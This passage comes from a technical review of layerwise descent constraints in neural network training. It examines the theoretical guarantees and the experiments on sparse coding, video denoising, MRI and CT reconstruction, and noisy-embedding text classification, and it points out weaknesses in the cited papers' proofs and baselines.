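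The weights can be negative. In the example above, they are −0.14, 0.26 and 1.05 for the three layers. A negative weight on the first layer means the training step raises that layer's loss, since a higher first-layer loss gives the second layer a looser limit. The cap restrains this increase because the multiplier $\lambda_1$ grows faster as $F_1$ rises further above $(1-\alpha)f_0$, and eventually makes the weight positive again.

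Without the cap, a layer can move away from the solution. Hadou and colleagues saw this in the first layer of a ten-layer sparse coding network that they trained with constraints only from the second layer onwards. They concluded that the direction an unconstrained layer takes is largely arbitrary, but the weighted sum suggests a more specific explanation. With $\lambda_1 = 0$, the first layer's weight is $-(1-\alpha)\lambda_2$. This is negative whenever the second constraint is active, so training then rewards a bad first layer.

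Even if the method amounts to a weighted sum of layer losses, supervising the intermediate layers directly, with a fixed positive weight on each layer's loss, may not have the same effect. Fixed positive weights train every layer to be as accurate as possible, while the constraints require only steady progress and stop affecting training once a layer makes enough of it. Also, as the cosine example earlier showed, a non-convex problem may have no fixed weights that give the constrained solution. Neither difference implies that the constrained network is more robust. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues compare their method only with ERM, so their experiments don't show whether its effect comes from the constraints or from giving every layer a loss.

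Hadou and colleagues come closer to testing this. They used greyscale CIFAR-10 images, each with 1,024 pixels, and a random matrix $D$ with 1,228 columns. The constraint required each of the ten layers to reduce the average distance to the correct $y$ by at least 5%. They compared constrained training with ordinary training and with two methods that train the layers one at a time, each layer with its own loss. One freezes the earlier layers and the other keeps training them.

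The constrained and ordinary networks were equally accurate at the last layer on data similar to their training data. The middle layers barely improved the output under ordinary training or either layer-by-layer method. When Hadou and colleagues added noise to the images, networks trained by these three methods had larger errors than the constrained network at every noise level, and the gap between the constrained and ordinary networks widened as the noise grew. Adding noise to the layers during training did little to help the ordinary network on these images.

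This is some evidence that a loss at each layer is not enough. But neither paper tests training the whole network at once on a fixed weighted sum of the losses. That differs from training layers in sequence, where a layer trained early is not adjusted to help the layers after it.

The same group's later papers don't settle the matter either, because they leave out fixed-weight supervision of the layers. In *Unrolled Graph Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization*, Hadou and Ribeiro (2025) trained networks to solve quadratic optimisation problems. Layerwise constraints lowered the mean squared error of the solutions from 0.454 to 0.133 on in-distribution problems. In their 2026 paper, they found a trade-off on larger problems. The constraints cut the average violation of the problem's limits from 0.553% to 0.024%, but raised the gap to the best objective value from 3.30% to 4.28%.

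### When no network can meet the constraints

The required reductions multiply, so even a modest $\alpha$ becomes demanding in a deep network. The table gives the share of $f_0$ that may remain after the last layer:

| $\alpha$ | 12 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 78% | 62% |
| 0.05 | 54% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 6.9% | 0.47% |
| 0.5 | 0.024% | 0.000006% |

If we set $f_0$ to 0.69 for a two-label classifier, the loss of a pure guess, then with $\alpha = 0.2$ and 24 layers the final loss must be at most 0.0033. Every wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, because the classifier gave the correct label a probability of at most one half. The classifier would therefore have to be right on at least 99.5% of inputs, which it can't do if noise has made more than a few of them ambiguous. A more ordinary final loss of 0.2 allows an $\alpha$ of only about 0.05.

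If no network meets a constraint, its multiplier keeps growing and the constraint crowds out the actual task. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues therefore adopt a relaxation from earlier work on "resilient" constrained learning. Each constraint gets a slack $u_l \ge 0$, an amount by which the network may exceed the limit, and the training loss gains a charge for using it:

$$F_l \le (1-\alpha)F_{l-1}+u_l,\qquad \text{charge}=\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l u_l^2 .$$

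For given multipliers the best slack is $u_l = \lambda_l/\beta$. Substituting this into the Lagrangian changes the multiplier update to

$$\lambda_l \leftarrow \max\Big\{0,\ \Big(1-\frac{\eta}{\beta}\Big)\lambda_l+\eta\,v_l\Big\},$$

where $v_l$ is the violation $F_l-(1-\alpha)F_{l-1}$. (The paper's appendix prints the factor as $1-1/\beta$, which agrees with the derivation only when $\eta = 1$.) Each multiplier now shrinks slightly at every step. If a violation stays at 0.05 and $\beta = 1$, the multiplier settles at $\beta v_l = 0.05$ instead of growing without limit.

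This has a consequence that the paper does not discuss. Once every multiplier has settled at $\beta v_l$, or at zero where the constraint holds, the network's weights are at a stationary point of

$$F_L+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \max(0,v_l)^2 .$$

That is a penalty with a fixed weight, so the relaxed method ends up as a regulariser on squared violations. The changing multipliers affect only how training reaches the solution. The equivalence isn't exact in the video experiments, where Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues reset the slacks to zero after every pass through the data to get closer to the original constraints. It doesn't apply to the RoBERTa test above, which used no slack.

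It probably does matter for their study of different values of $\alpha$, which trained RoBERTa with slack and $\beta = 1$. Accuracy under strong noise was about 10 points higher at the most demanding setting, $\alpha = 0.5$, than with no required descent. Meeting the constraints at that setting would require a last-layer loss of about one seventeen-millionth of $f_0$. A classifier of noisy text is unlikely to achieve this, so the gain presumably came from a steady penalty on slow progress while the constraints remained unmet.

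Some values of $\alpha$ in the appendix do not fit the definition in the main text. For Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers, the appendix gives $\alpha = 0.95$ and $f_0 = 12$. If each layer had to remove 95% of the loss, the limit at the second layer would be 0.03. If each layer may instead keep 95%, the limit at the last layer is 2.3, a realistic loss for predicting the next token. Hadou and Ribeiro define $\alpha$ as the share kept in both of their papers. The first uses 0.98, and one experiment in the second uses 1.05, which lets the quantity they control rise by 5% per layer.

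Two of the video models have values of 6.5 and 5.5, which fit neither definition. If these values were reductions, the losses would have to be negative, and if they were shares kept, the loss could grow more than fivefold at each layer. They must use another parameterisation, which the appendix does not explain.

Training can fail even with slack. In three runs of a seven-layer video model, the constrained network had an average RMSE between 131 and 138, compared with 13 to 19 for ordinary training. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues attribute such failures to poor convergence of the multiplier method, and advise developers to check at the end of training that the network meets its constraints.

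### What the theorems guarantee

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues support the method with three theoretical results, which use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | share of the loss that each layer must remove |
| $\zeta$ | likely error from replacing a true average with one over $N$ training examples; shrinks as $N$ grows |
| $\delta$ | probability that a guarantee fails |
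| $C$ | Lipschitz constant of the loss, the most it can change per unit of change in the network's output |
| $\nu$ | how closely networks of this design can approximate an arbitrary function; smaller is better |
| $\rho$ | size of the multipliers |
| $\tau$ | distance between the training and the shifted distribution, measured in both directions and summed |

The constrained learning theorem, which Chamon, Paternain and colleagues proved, justifies using multipliers at all. Let $P^*$ be the lowest final loss that a network can achieve under the constraints, and $\hat D^*$ the value that the multiplier method finds from the training examples. Then

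$$|P^*-\hat D^*|\le C\nu+\rho\zeta \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_l-(1-\alpha)F_{l-1}\le\zeta ,$$

each with probability $1-\delta$. In words, the method comes close to the best constrained loss and nearly meets each constraint, provided that the network is flexible and the examples are plentiful. Constraints that are hard to meet have large multipliers, which increase $\rho$ and weaken the first guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the loss is bounded, that training reaches a stationary point of the max-min problem, and that some network meets every constraint with room to spare. The table of reductions above suggests that this last assumption often fails.

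The probability applies to one layer at a time. If $\delta$ is 5% and failures are independent, all 24 constraints of a 24-layer network hold with a probability of only 29%. The convergence theorem allows for occasional failures. Let $F^*$ be the lowest average loss that any function could achieve. As the number of layers $l$ goes to infinity,

$$\lim_{l\to\infty}\ \min_{k\le l}\,(F_k-F^*)\ \le\ \frac1\alpha\left(\zeta+\frac{C\delta\nu}{1-\delta}\right).$$

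The proof follows the gap $F_l - F^*$ from layer to layer. A layer that meets its constraint multiplies the gap by at most $1-\alpha$ and adds an error of at most $\zeta$. Later layers shrink that error, so the errors add up to at most $\zeta/\alpha$.

The term with $\nu$ covers layers that break their constraint, and the proof's argument for it is weak. The proof bounds the gap at such a layer by $C\nu$ by assuming that transformers can approximate any function to within $\nu$, but this assumption guarantees only that some weights do so, and the trained weights may not be among them. Replacing $C\nu$ with the largest possible loss $B$ repairs the step and gives $\frac1\alpha\big(\zeta+\frac{\delta B}{1-\delta}\big)$. The earlier theorem of Hadou and colleagues has this safer form, with a bound on the gradient's size in place of $B$.

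The third result concerns shifted data. It assumes that moving from one distribution to the other changes the average loss by at most $C$ times the distance between them. Each descent constraint then still holds on the shifted distribution up to an error of $\zeta+C\tau$. The same argument as before gives

$$\lim_{l\to\infty}\ \min_{k\le l}\,(F'_k-F'^*)\ \le\ \frac1\alpha\left(\zeta+C\tau+\frac{C\delta\nu}{1-\delta}\right),$$

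where the primes mark losses on the shifted distribution. Suppose that $\zeta = 0.01$, $C\tau = 0.05$ and the last term is negligible. The bound is 0.12 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.3 for $\alpha = 0.2$. For $\alpha = 0.05$ it is 1.2, which is worse than the 0.69 that a two-label classifier gets by guessing.

Both bounds apply to the best layer so far in an infinitely deep network, but a real network has a fixed number of layers and uses the output of the last one. Hadou and colleagues prove a version for finite depth, and Hadou and Ribeiro extend it to any bounded, nonnegative quantity. This version bounds the expected value at the last of $L$ layers, with an extra term equal to the starting value times $(1-\delta)^L(1-\alpha)^L$. For ten layers that each remove 5%, this term can be as large as 60% of the starting value.

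The constraints can also be impossible to meet in a very deep network. If noise makes some inputs ambiguous, the lowest possible loss $F^*$ is above zero, and no layer can go below it. With $f_0 = 0.7$, $F^* = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the loss at the ninth layer must be at most about 0.094, which is below $F^*$. No network with nine or more layers can then meet every constraint, so the theorems, which assume a network that does, don't apply at that depth.

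A more basic problem is that the bound for shifted data does not compare constrained networks with ordinary ones. The assumption about distances applies to any network. Write $R_P^*$ and $R_Q^*$ for the lowest possible risks on the training distribution $P$ and the shifted distribution $Q$. For any network $f$, however trained, the assumption implies

$$R_Q(f)-R_Q^*\ \le\ \big[R_P(f)-R_P^*\big]+C\tau .$$

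The shift adds at most $C\tau$ here, but up to $C\tau/\alpha$ in the theorem, which is five times as much when $\alpha = 0.2$. An ordinary network that does well on familiar data therefore has at least as good a guarantee against the shift as a constrained one. Both are upper limits, so only experiments can show whether the constrained network does better in practice.

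## What do constraints gain and lose in image and video reconstruction?

Hadou and colleagues first tested descent constraints on two reconstruction tasks, and Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues later applied them to noisy video. Medical imaging is a useful comparison because researchers have tested networks restricted in other ways on scans from different machines and on unfamiliar kinds of image.

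### Sparse coding and inpainting

Hadou and colleagues found that constrained and ordinary ten-layer sparse coding networks were equally accurate on familiar images, but the constrained network's error grew more slowly as the images got noisier. They recomputed the correct answer for every noisy image, so the test measured whether a network could solve the changed problem, not whether it could ignore the noise.

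Sparse coding is supposed to keep the total size of the entries in a network's output small. This total shrank at every layer of the constrained network, but barely changed from the first layer to the ninth in the ordinary one.

The constrained network was also trained with random noise added between its layers, which could have explained its robustness. But the same noise did little to help the ordinary network with noisy images, although it did help with noise between the layers. Hadou and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the robustness to noisy images comes entirely from the constraints, because their control was trained with noise in the estimate passed between layers, while the test added noise to the image itself. A stronger baseline would be an ordinary network trained on noisy images with recomputed answers, which they did not report.

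Their other task was inpainting, where a network fills in a missing part of a picture. They masked the central 24 by 24 pixels of 64-by-64-pixel colour photographs of faces from the CelebA-HQ dataset, about 14% of each image. The network, GLOW-Prox, has five layers. Each layer adjusts its estimate to better match the visible pixels, then converts it into a code $z$ in which more probable faces lie closer to zero. It shrinks the code to $z/(1+\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is learned during training, and converts the result back into an image.

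Here the constraints required the average mismatch with the visible pixels and the average length of $z$ to each shrink by at least 5% per layer, and neither constraint involved the true image. After five layers, the average length could be at most $0.95^5$, or 77%, of its starting value.

On clean inputs, the constrained and ordinary networks produced almost identical pictures. When Hadou and colleagues added noise to the inputs, both networks got worse, but the ordinary one did so faster and distorted facial features more. Both networks filled in the face gradually on clean inputs, so gradual progress can't explain the difference. However, the length of the code fell steadily in the constrained network and fluctuated in the ordinary one. The constrained network was also trained with noise between its layers, and Hadou and colleagues did not report inpainting results for an ordinary network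 trained with the same noise, so the noise may account for part of the gain.

### Video denoising

The video experiments include the missing comparison, because Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues trained both the constrained and the ordinary networks on noisy frames. They used three datasets of surveillance footage (Avenue, ShanghaiTech and UCSD) and three kinds of transformer. The Vision Transformer (ViT) is a standard pretrained image model with 12 layers that processes each frame separately. The Deep Unfolded Sequential Transformer (DUST) and the Unrolled Transformer (UT) process sequences of frames and have three, five or seven layers, which copy steps of optimisation algorithms.

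In the main comparison, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues trained the models at a noise level of $\gamma_{\text{train}} = 0.13$ and chose each model's depth using validation data. They judged the constrained network better in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset, comparable in three and slightly worse in one. On UCSD, all three constrained models had a lower RMSE at noise levels of 1 and above.

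The appendix gives the RMSE averaged over nine test noise levels, from 0.01 to 1.5. Only three of these levels (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) are ID, so the average mostly reflects OOD performance. Here are the figures for whichever depth had the lowest average:

| Model | Training | Avenue | ShanghaiTech | UCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUST | constrained | 14.5 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| DUST | ordinary | 15.9 | 13.5 | 13.3 |
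| UT | constrained | 12.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| UT | ordinary | 13.4 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| ViT | constrained | 7.1 | 7.0 | 23.2 |
| ViT | ordinary | 7.1 | 7.4 | 23.5 |

The constrained networks do as well or better everywhere except for UT on ShanghaiTech. This does not quite match the main text, where UT on Avenue is the case in which OOD performance suffered. Both could be right, since the averages include ID levels and the selected depths may differ. But on Avenue the constrained UT has the lower average at every depth, while on ShanghaiTech the ordinary UT has the lower average at five and seven layers.

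Most of the gains are small. At this training noise, the constraint lowers the average RMSE in 17 of the 21 combinations of model, depth and dataset, and the median change across all 21 is a reduction of about 0.4. The appendix gives one value per combination and no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller differences would persist if the models were retrained.

UT on ShanghaiTech shows why counting wins is not enough. The robustness curves of the constrained and ordinary models cross near $\gamma = 0.75$, almost six times the training noise. The constrained model has the higher error at all three ID levels and at half of the OOD levels tested (0.2, 0.25 and 0.5), although Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues describe the result as giving up ID accuracy for robustness. It has a clear advantage only at 1.0 and 1.5, where the noise is at least as large as the spread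 of the clean pixel values. A developer who expects noise of up to 0.5 should prefer the ordinary model here, however often the noise occurs.

For ViT on UCSD, the constrained model similarly reconstructs slightly worse at low noise and better at high noise. For seven-layer DUST on Avenue, trained at noise level 0.15, the constrained model's advantage is instead largest at low noise and shrinks as the noise grows. The ordinary seven-layer network had an average RMSE of 30.6, twice that of its three-layer version, so much of the gain came from avoiding a poor training run.

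### Depth and failed runs

If each layer must make progress, more layers should bring the output closer to the right answer. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues report this effect for DUST trained on clean UCSD video, for which all noise is OOD. The average RMSE of the constrained network fell from 19.2 with three layers to 14.4 with seven, while that of the ordinary network stayed at about 19.4. The appendix allows the same comparison for the other cases trained on clean video:

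| Model and dataset | Constrained: 3, 5, 7 layers | Ordinary: 3, 5, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|
| DUST, UCSD | 19.2, 17.5, 14.4 | 19.3, 19.5, 19.4 |
| DUST, Avenue | 21.1, 17.7, 16.2 | 19.7, 21.1, 19.4 |
| DUST, ShanghaiTech | 19.3, 18.6, 131.1 | 19.4, 19.2, 19.2 |
| UT, UCSD | 15.1, 15.2, 15.0 | 15.4, 15.7, 12.4 |
| UT, Avenue | 16.8, 16.5, 16.6 | 16.2, 14.8, 15.0 |
| UT, ShanghaiTech | 17.7, 17.7, 14.6 | 18.5, 18.6, 16.8 |

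Depth also helps constrained DUST on Avenue, but it doesn't help constrained UT on Avenue or UCSD. On UCSD, the ordinary UT improves with seven layers instead and ends up well ahead. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues explain the benefit of depth with their convergence theorem, but the theorem applies equally to both architectures, so it can't explain why depth helps constrained DUST and mostly doesn't help constrained UT.

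The value of 131.1 comes from one of the failed runs mentioned earlier. Seven-layer constrained DUST failed on ShanghaiTech at training noise levels of 0, 0.09 and 0.11, but at 0.13 and 0.15 it reached 13.1 and 12.0, better than ordinary training. Five-layer constrained DUST also failed on UCSD at 0.11, with an RMSE of 105.8 against 21.0 for the ordinary network. Raising the training noise from 0.11 to 0.13 is unlikely to make impossible constraints possible, so the optimisation probably failed. The settings may also have been a poor fit, since Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues tuned them once per architecture at a training noise of 0.15 and reused them everywhere, and all four failures occurred at lower levels.

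Ordinary training sometimes failed too. At a training noise of 0.13, seven-layer DUST had an average RMSE of about 63 on both Avenue and UCSD, while the constrained versions reached 14.5 and 12.4. Across the appendix's 105 settings, four constrained runs and two ordinary ones had an average RMSE above 60, and all six used DUST. Failures this large are easy to detect because the output is poor even on familiar data, and the main loss is the computing time for another run.

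### Training noise in MRI

Medical imaging papers usually report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB). If pixel values run from 0 to 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = -20\log_{10}(\text{RMSE}),$$

so a higher value is better. A gain of 1 dB means an RMSE about 11% lower, and a gain of 6 dB halves it. On this scale, the median improvement in the video experiments is about 0.3 dB.

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures the spatial frequencies that make up an image, and measuring only a quarter of them shortens the scan. A network then has to reconstruct the image from the incomplete data. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (Wattad, Shor and Bronstein, 2025) trained such networks on brain scans from the fastMRI dataset and tested them on M4Raw, a dataset from low-field scanners. It compared U-Net, a convolutional network,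 with a pretrained vision transformer. The scanner sampled frequencies either along parallel lines (Cartesian) or along spokes through the centre (radial).

Wattad and colleagues did not impose constraints in the formal sense. They added disturbances during training, which similarly favour networks that tolerate small changes. One kind was random noise in the image. Another shifted the sampling positions at random, and a third changed them in the direction that most increased the network's error. The table shows the resulting changes in PSNR, in dB, for networks with a fixed sampling pattern:

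| Network and sampling | Disturbance | On fastMRI | On M4Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Cartesian | image noise | −0.06 | −0.36 |
| | random positions | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| | adversarial positions | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| U-Net, Cartesian | image noise | −0.25 | −1.50 |
| | random positions | −0.48 | −0.46 |
| | adversarial positions | −0.32 | +0.10 |
| Transformer, radial | image noise | −0.05 | −0.13 |
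| | random positions | −0.14 | +0.01 |
| | adversarial positions | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| U-Net, radial | image noise | −0.33 | +0.58 |
| | random positions | −0.37 | +0.57 |
| | adversarial positions | −0.20 | +0.41 |

The disturbances lowered quality on in-distribution scans in 11 of the 12 cases, by less than 0.5 dB each time. Their effect on scans from the other scanners ranged from a loss of 1.5 dB to a gain of almost 0.6 dB, and both extremes came from image noise in a U-Net. The disturbances therefore did not reliably improve robustness in exchange for the small in-distribution loss.

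Wattad and colleagues conclude that networks with fixed sampling patterns consistently benefit from shifting the sampling positions, but in their figures shifting made results worse in two of eight cases and improved them by less than 0.05 dB in two others. They argue that misplaced samples cause streaks and blurring across the whole image, much as a different scanner would, whereas image noise affects each pixel independently. This explanation fits the Cartesian results but not those of the radial U-Net, for which image noise worked at least as well.

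Wattad and colleagues improved accuracy both in and out of distribution by letting training choose the sampling pattern along with the network's weights. PSNR rose by 0.5 to 5.2 dB on fastMRI without any added disturbance, and by 0.5 to 4.4 dB on M4Raw, which comes from other scanners. At least four fifths of each gain therefore carried over. Unlike a constraint, this change gives the system more freedom. The learned pattern presumably collects more useful information in any brain scan, which would explain why there was no trade-off.

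van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems*, offer a more systematic way to choose the disturbances. They train against the worst change in the data within a set distance, but only allow changes to the measurement that a given image produces. The images themselves stay the same. This covers both noise and errors in the model of the scanner. They prove an upper bound on the worst-case error that includes a penalty on the reconstruction network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the output can move when the measurement changes. Standard worst-case training also allows changes to the images, and so can be more cautious than the problem requires. In experiments on deblurring and computed tomography (CT), their method was more robust than both standard worst-case training and ordinary training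 on squared error. By design, it offers no protection when the images themselves are of a new kind.

### A learned prior against total variation in CT

A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from different angles. With few angles or a low dose, many images fit the data about equally well, so the reconstruction method needs a prior, a rule for favouring some images over others. Total variation is a hand-designed prior that penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. It therefore favours flat regions with sharp edges, whatever the training images look like. A learned prior is learned from example images.

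Abo Oraig (2026), in *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT*, compared total variation with a small denoising network $D$. If $A$ is the operation that turns an image into measurements $y$, the learned method repeats the update

$$x \leftarrow D\big(x - \eta A^{\top}(Ax-y)\big).$$

The part in brackets moves the image $x$ a step of size $\eta$ towards agreement with the measurements, and the denoiser then makes the result look more like its training images. Abo Oraig tuned both methods on validation images.

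For simulated scans of 28-by-28-pixel images, with 20 angles and moderate noise, a denoiser trained on handwritten digits gave these PSNR values, averaged over three training runs:

| Test images | Total variation | Learned prior | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 20.69 | 24.05 | +3.36 |
| Letters (EMNIST) | 20.35 | 22.07 | +1.72 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 19.45 | 16.32 | −3.13 |
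| Shepp–Logan phantom (a standard test drawing of a head) | 19.50 | 14.96 | −4.55 |

The learned prior clearly outperforms total variation on digits and keeps half of its advantage on letters, which also consist of strokes. On clothing, it does worse than total variation by a similar margin. If we convert the averages to squared errors and apply the break-even formula, total variation has the lower overall error once roughly 28% of the images show clothing.

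Abo Oraig then trained the same kind of denoiser on images of clothing. It beat total variation by 2.2 dB on clothing, 1.4 dB on digits and 0.4 dB on letters, and came within 0.2 dB of total variation on the phantom. The earlier losses therefore came from the training images rather than from learned priors in general. Compared with the denoiser trained on digits, this one did around 2 dB worse on digits but more than 4 dB better on the two kinds of image where the first had failed. It may have transferred better because clothing has more varied shapes and shades of grey, but Abo Oraig did not test that explanation.

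On real CT slices, the learned prior had at most a small advantage over total variation. Abo Oraig trained the prior, a denoiser, on 8,960 slices and tested it on 40 patients, using three X-ray doses and three numbers of projection angles. Its PSNR ranged from 0.93 dB below total variation to 0.33 dB above it. On artificial images of ellipses and rectangles, the prior was 0.11 to 0.75 dB worse than total variation in the six conditions tested. These shapes suit total variation particularly well, so they are a poor guide to how the prior would do on another scanner or body part.

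Differences this small also depend on tuning. In an early comparison with 60 angles and the full dose, the learned prior was 0.85 dB behind. After Abo Oraig increased the tuning set from 6 slices to 20 and changed the starting image, the gap shrank to 0.17 dB. The study covers one small denoiser, and Abo Oraig chose some of the analyses after seeing results.

A learned prior can outperform total variation under a distribution shift. *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) tested several methods on MRI scans with a different contrast, in which the scanner suppresses the signal from fat. The quality of a learned variational network dropped under every sampling pattern, and another learned method did worse on average than filling the missing measurements with zeros. Total variation remained reliable, but the paper's best learned model beat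 it by about 0.45 dB on average. The fat-suppressed scans are noisier, which makes these comparisons less certain.

PSNR may also be the wrong measure for a medical image. Abo Oraig inserted small artificial lesions and measured how reliably a simple detector, told where to look, could distinguish images with and without them. On digits, the learned prior had the better PSNR but made lesions harder to detect, because it smoothed them away. When the digit-trained prior reconstructed clothing, it produced 0.38 false lesions per image, compared with 0.14 for total variation. On real CT slices, lesions were easier to detect with the learned prior than with total variation in all nine conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in six. But the learned prior was never significantly better than filtered back-projection, a much simpler method whose PSNR was about 1 dB lower.

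## What do layerwise constraints gain and lose in language models?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues added random noise to these embeddings, with standard deviation $\gamma\sigma_x$ as in the video experiments, and trained and tested text classifiers on the result. The noise stands in for corrupted text such as typing errors, but unlike a wrong letter, it can be made gradually stronger or weaker.

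### Embedding noise and privacy

Noise on embeddings also has a direct use. Suppose a user wants an answer from a model on a company's server but doesn't want the company to read the question. The user's device can add noise to the embeddings and send only the noisy version. *Token-Level Privacy in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a common way to obtain local differential privacy, which *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) defines for a randomised procedure $M$. The procedure has privacy level $\varepsilon$ if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

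$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S].$$

With a small $\varepsilon$, any two texts produce almost the same distribution of noisy messages, so the server learns little about which text the user had. In a variant in *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026), the device runs the first part of the model and adds noise to its output, and the server runs the rest.

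Stronger noise gives more privacy but lowers accuracy, so a model that tolerates noise better could offer more privacy at the same accuracy. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues leave this to future work and don't calculate $\varepsilon$ for their noise levels. A rough calculation suggests that these levels would hide very little. The 24-layer version of RoBERTa uses embeddings of 1,024 numbers. If tokens had independent random embeddings, two of them would typically be about $\sigma_x\sqrt{2\times 1024}$, or $45\sigma_x$, apart. Noise at $\gamma = 2$ typically moves an embedding about $2\sigma_x$ along the line between them, but the embedding would have to move more than $22\sigma_x$ to end up closer to the wrong token. A server that knows the embedding table could therefore recover nearly every token by looking up the closest entry. Real embeddings are less spread out because related words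 have similar ones, but even if two tokens were only a quarter as far apart, the lookup would choose the wrong one only about 0.2% of the time.

The experiments lack a baseline based on the lookup. This baseline would replace each noisy embedding with the nearest real one and then run an ordinary classifier. Clean text would pass through unchanged, so clean accuracy would not fall.

### Film reviews and sentence pairs

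The main experiments used IMDb, where the model classifies a film review as positive or negative, and MNLI, where it decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT. They also trained the Unrolled Transformer (UT) from the video experiments, which started from random weights on top of DistilBERT's word embeddings. All models had a training noise level of 0.8, so test noise up to 0.8 counts as ID.

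The appendix summarises each robustness curve by the area under it, and a larger area is better:

| Model | IMDb: constrained | IMDb: ordinary | MNLI: constrained | MNLI: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.828 | 1.719 | 1.742 | 1.694 |
| DistilBERT | 1.738 | 1.704 | 1.328 | 1.322 |
| UT, 3 layers | 1.740 | 1.735 | 0.930 | 0.926 |
| UT, 5 layers | 1.727 | 1.729 | 0.930 | 0.927 |
| UT, 7 layers | 1.726 | 1.724 | 0.929 | 0.925 |
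| UT, 9 layers | 1.724 | 1.724 | 0.928 | 0.929 |

These areas are too large for the test noise range of 0 to 1 given in the paper's text, because accuracy can't exceed 1. They imply a range about twice as wide, which matches the axes on the slides that Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues presented at ICML. Halving an area therefore gives roughly the average accuracy across noise levels. On IMDb, the constraint raised this average by about 5 points for RoBERTa and a little under 2 for DistilBERT. On MNLI, the gains were about 2 points for RoBERTa and 0.3 for DistilBERT.

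The constraint changed the UT's average by less than 0.3 points in either direction. On MNLI, the UT averages about 45% with or without the constraint, and guessing would give about 33%, so it has learned little that noise could damage. On IMDb, the three-layer UT was already robust without the constraint. Its area is larger than that of either unconstrained pretrained model and almost as large as that of the constrained DistilBERT. For a user who expects a wide range of noise, switching from DistilBERT to the unconstrained UT would have helped about as much as adding the constraint to DistilBERT.

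In-distribution accuracy was similar with and without the constraint in these cases. The clearest exception was DistilBERT on IMDb, where the constrained model was slightly less accurate at low noise.

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit more from the constraints, but this is hard to conclude from two pretrained models that also differ in depth and pretraining. Without constraints, RoBERTa may just have had more room to improve. When both versions were trained on IMDb with noise of 0.2, the unconstrained model's loss stayed high until the last few layers and rose sharply at the nineteenth, while the constrained model's loss fell smoothly across layers.

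### The best of five runs

The areas in the table come from the best of five runs for each method, which favours methods whose results vary more. For normally distributed results, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If two methods have the same mean but one has a standard deviation of 2 points and the other of 1, the more variable method will appear about 1.2 points better on average.

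Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues used the five constrained runs to search over the method's settings, because they had found it more sensitive to them than in the video experiments. In the five ordinary runs, they kept the settings fixed and changed only the random seed, so only the constrained models were tuned.

This could easily account for the smallest gains. It would explain DistilBERT's lead on IMDb if the standard deviation of the constrained runs were about 1.5 points higher than that of the ordinary runs, and RoBERTa's lead on MNLI if it were about 2 points higher. Explaining RoBERTa's lead on IMDb would require a difference of 4 to 5 points, which is less plausible. The appendix doesn't give the spread of the runs, so these comparisons are rough.

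### How demanding should the constraint be?

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate experiment with RoBERTa on IMDb by averaging over three seeds. They set the training noise to 1.0 and varied $\alpha$, the share of the loss that each layer must remove, from 0 to 0.5. At a test noise of 1.65, accuracy rose from 65% at $\alpha = 0$ to over 75% at $\alpha = 0.5$.

The constraints reduced ID accuracy very little, by less than 0.3% according to the main text and about 0.03% according to the appendix. On the standard IMDb test set of 25,000 reviews, that is about 75 or 8 reviews. With a gain of 10 points on very noisy inputs, the break-even share of such inputs is 2.9% for the larger figure, as calculated earlier, and 0.3% for the smaller one.

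Accuracy also hardly changed at a test noise of 1.05, which is out of distribution because it is slightly above the training noise. The benefit must start between 1.05 and 1.65. A user whose data is only slightly noisier than the training data would gain almost nothing from a stricter constraint.

Setting $\alpha = 0$ still requires that the average loss never rise from one layer to the next, so this experiment doesn't compare constrained with ordinary training. The 10-point benefit comes from requiring faster progress, probably through the steady penalty described earlier.

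Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues varied the multipliers' step size from 0.001 to 0.1, and accuracy stayed similar at all three noise levels they tested.

If gradual descent protects the network, it should also occur on individual inputs. In the RoBERTa test described earlier, the loss on individual reviews fell in 70.8% of the steps and didn't fall in the other seven or so per review. The paper gives no such figure for an ordinary network, so it isn't clear how much difference the constraint made. To test the proposed explanation more directly than average accuracy does, one could check whether the reviews with the steadiest descent were the ones that RoBERTa still classified correctly under noise.

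### Uniform noise and spelling errors

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues tested RoBERTa on IMDb with two other kinds of corruption. The first was uniform noise between $-\sqrt3\,\gamma$ and $\sqrt3\,\gamma$. Its variance is $(2\sqrt3\,\gamma)^2/12 = \gamma^2$, the same as for normal noise with standard deviation $\gamma$. The constrained model again lost accuracy more slowly. But this test is nearly the same as the one with normal noise, because the network's first operations are weighted sums over hundreds of embedding entries, and the sum of many independent noise values is close to normally distributed for either kind of noise.

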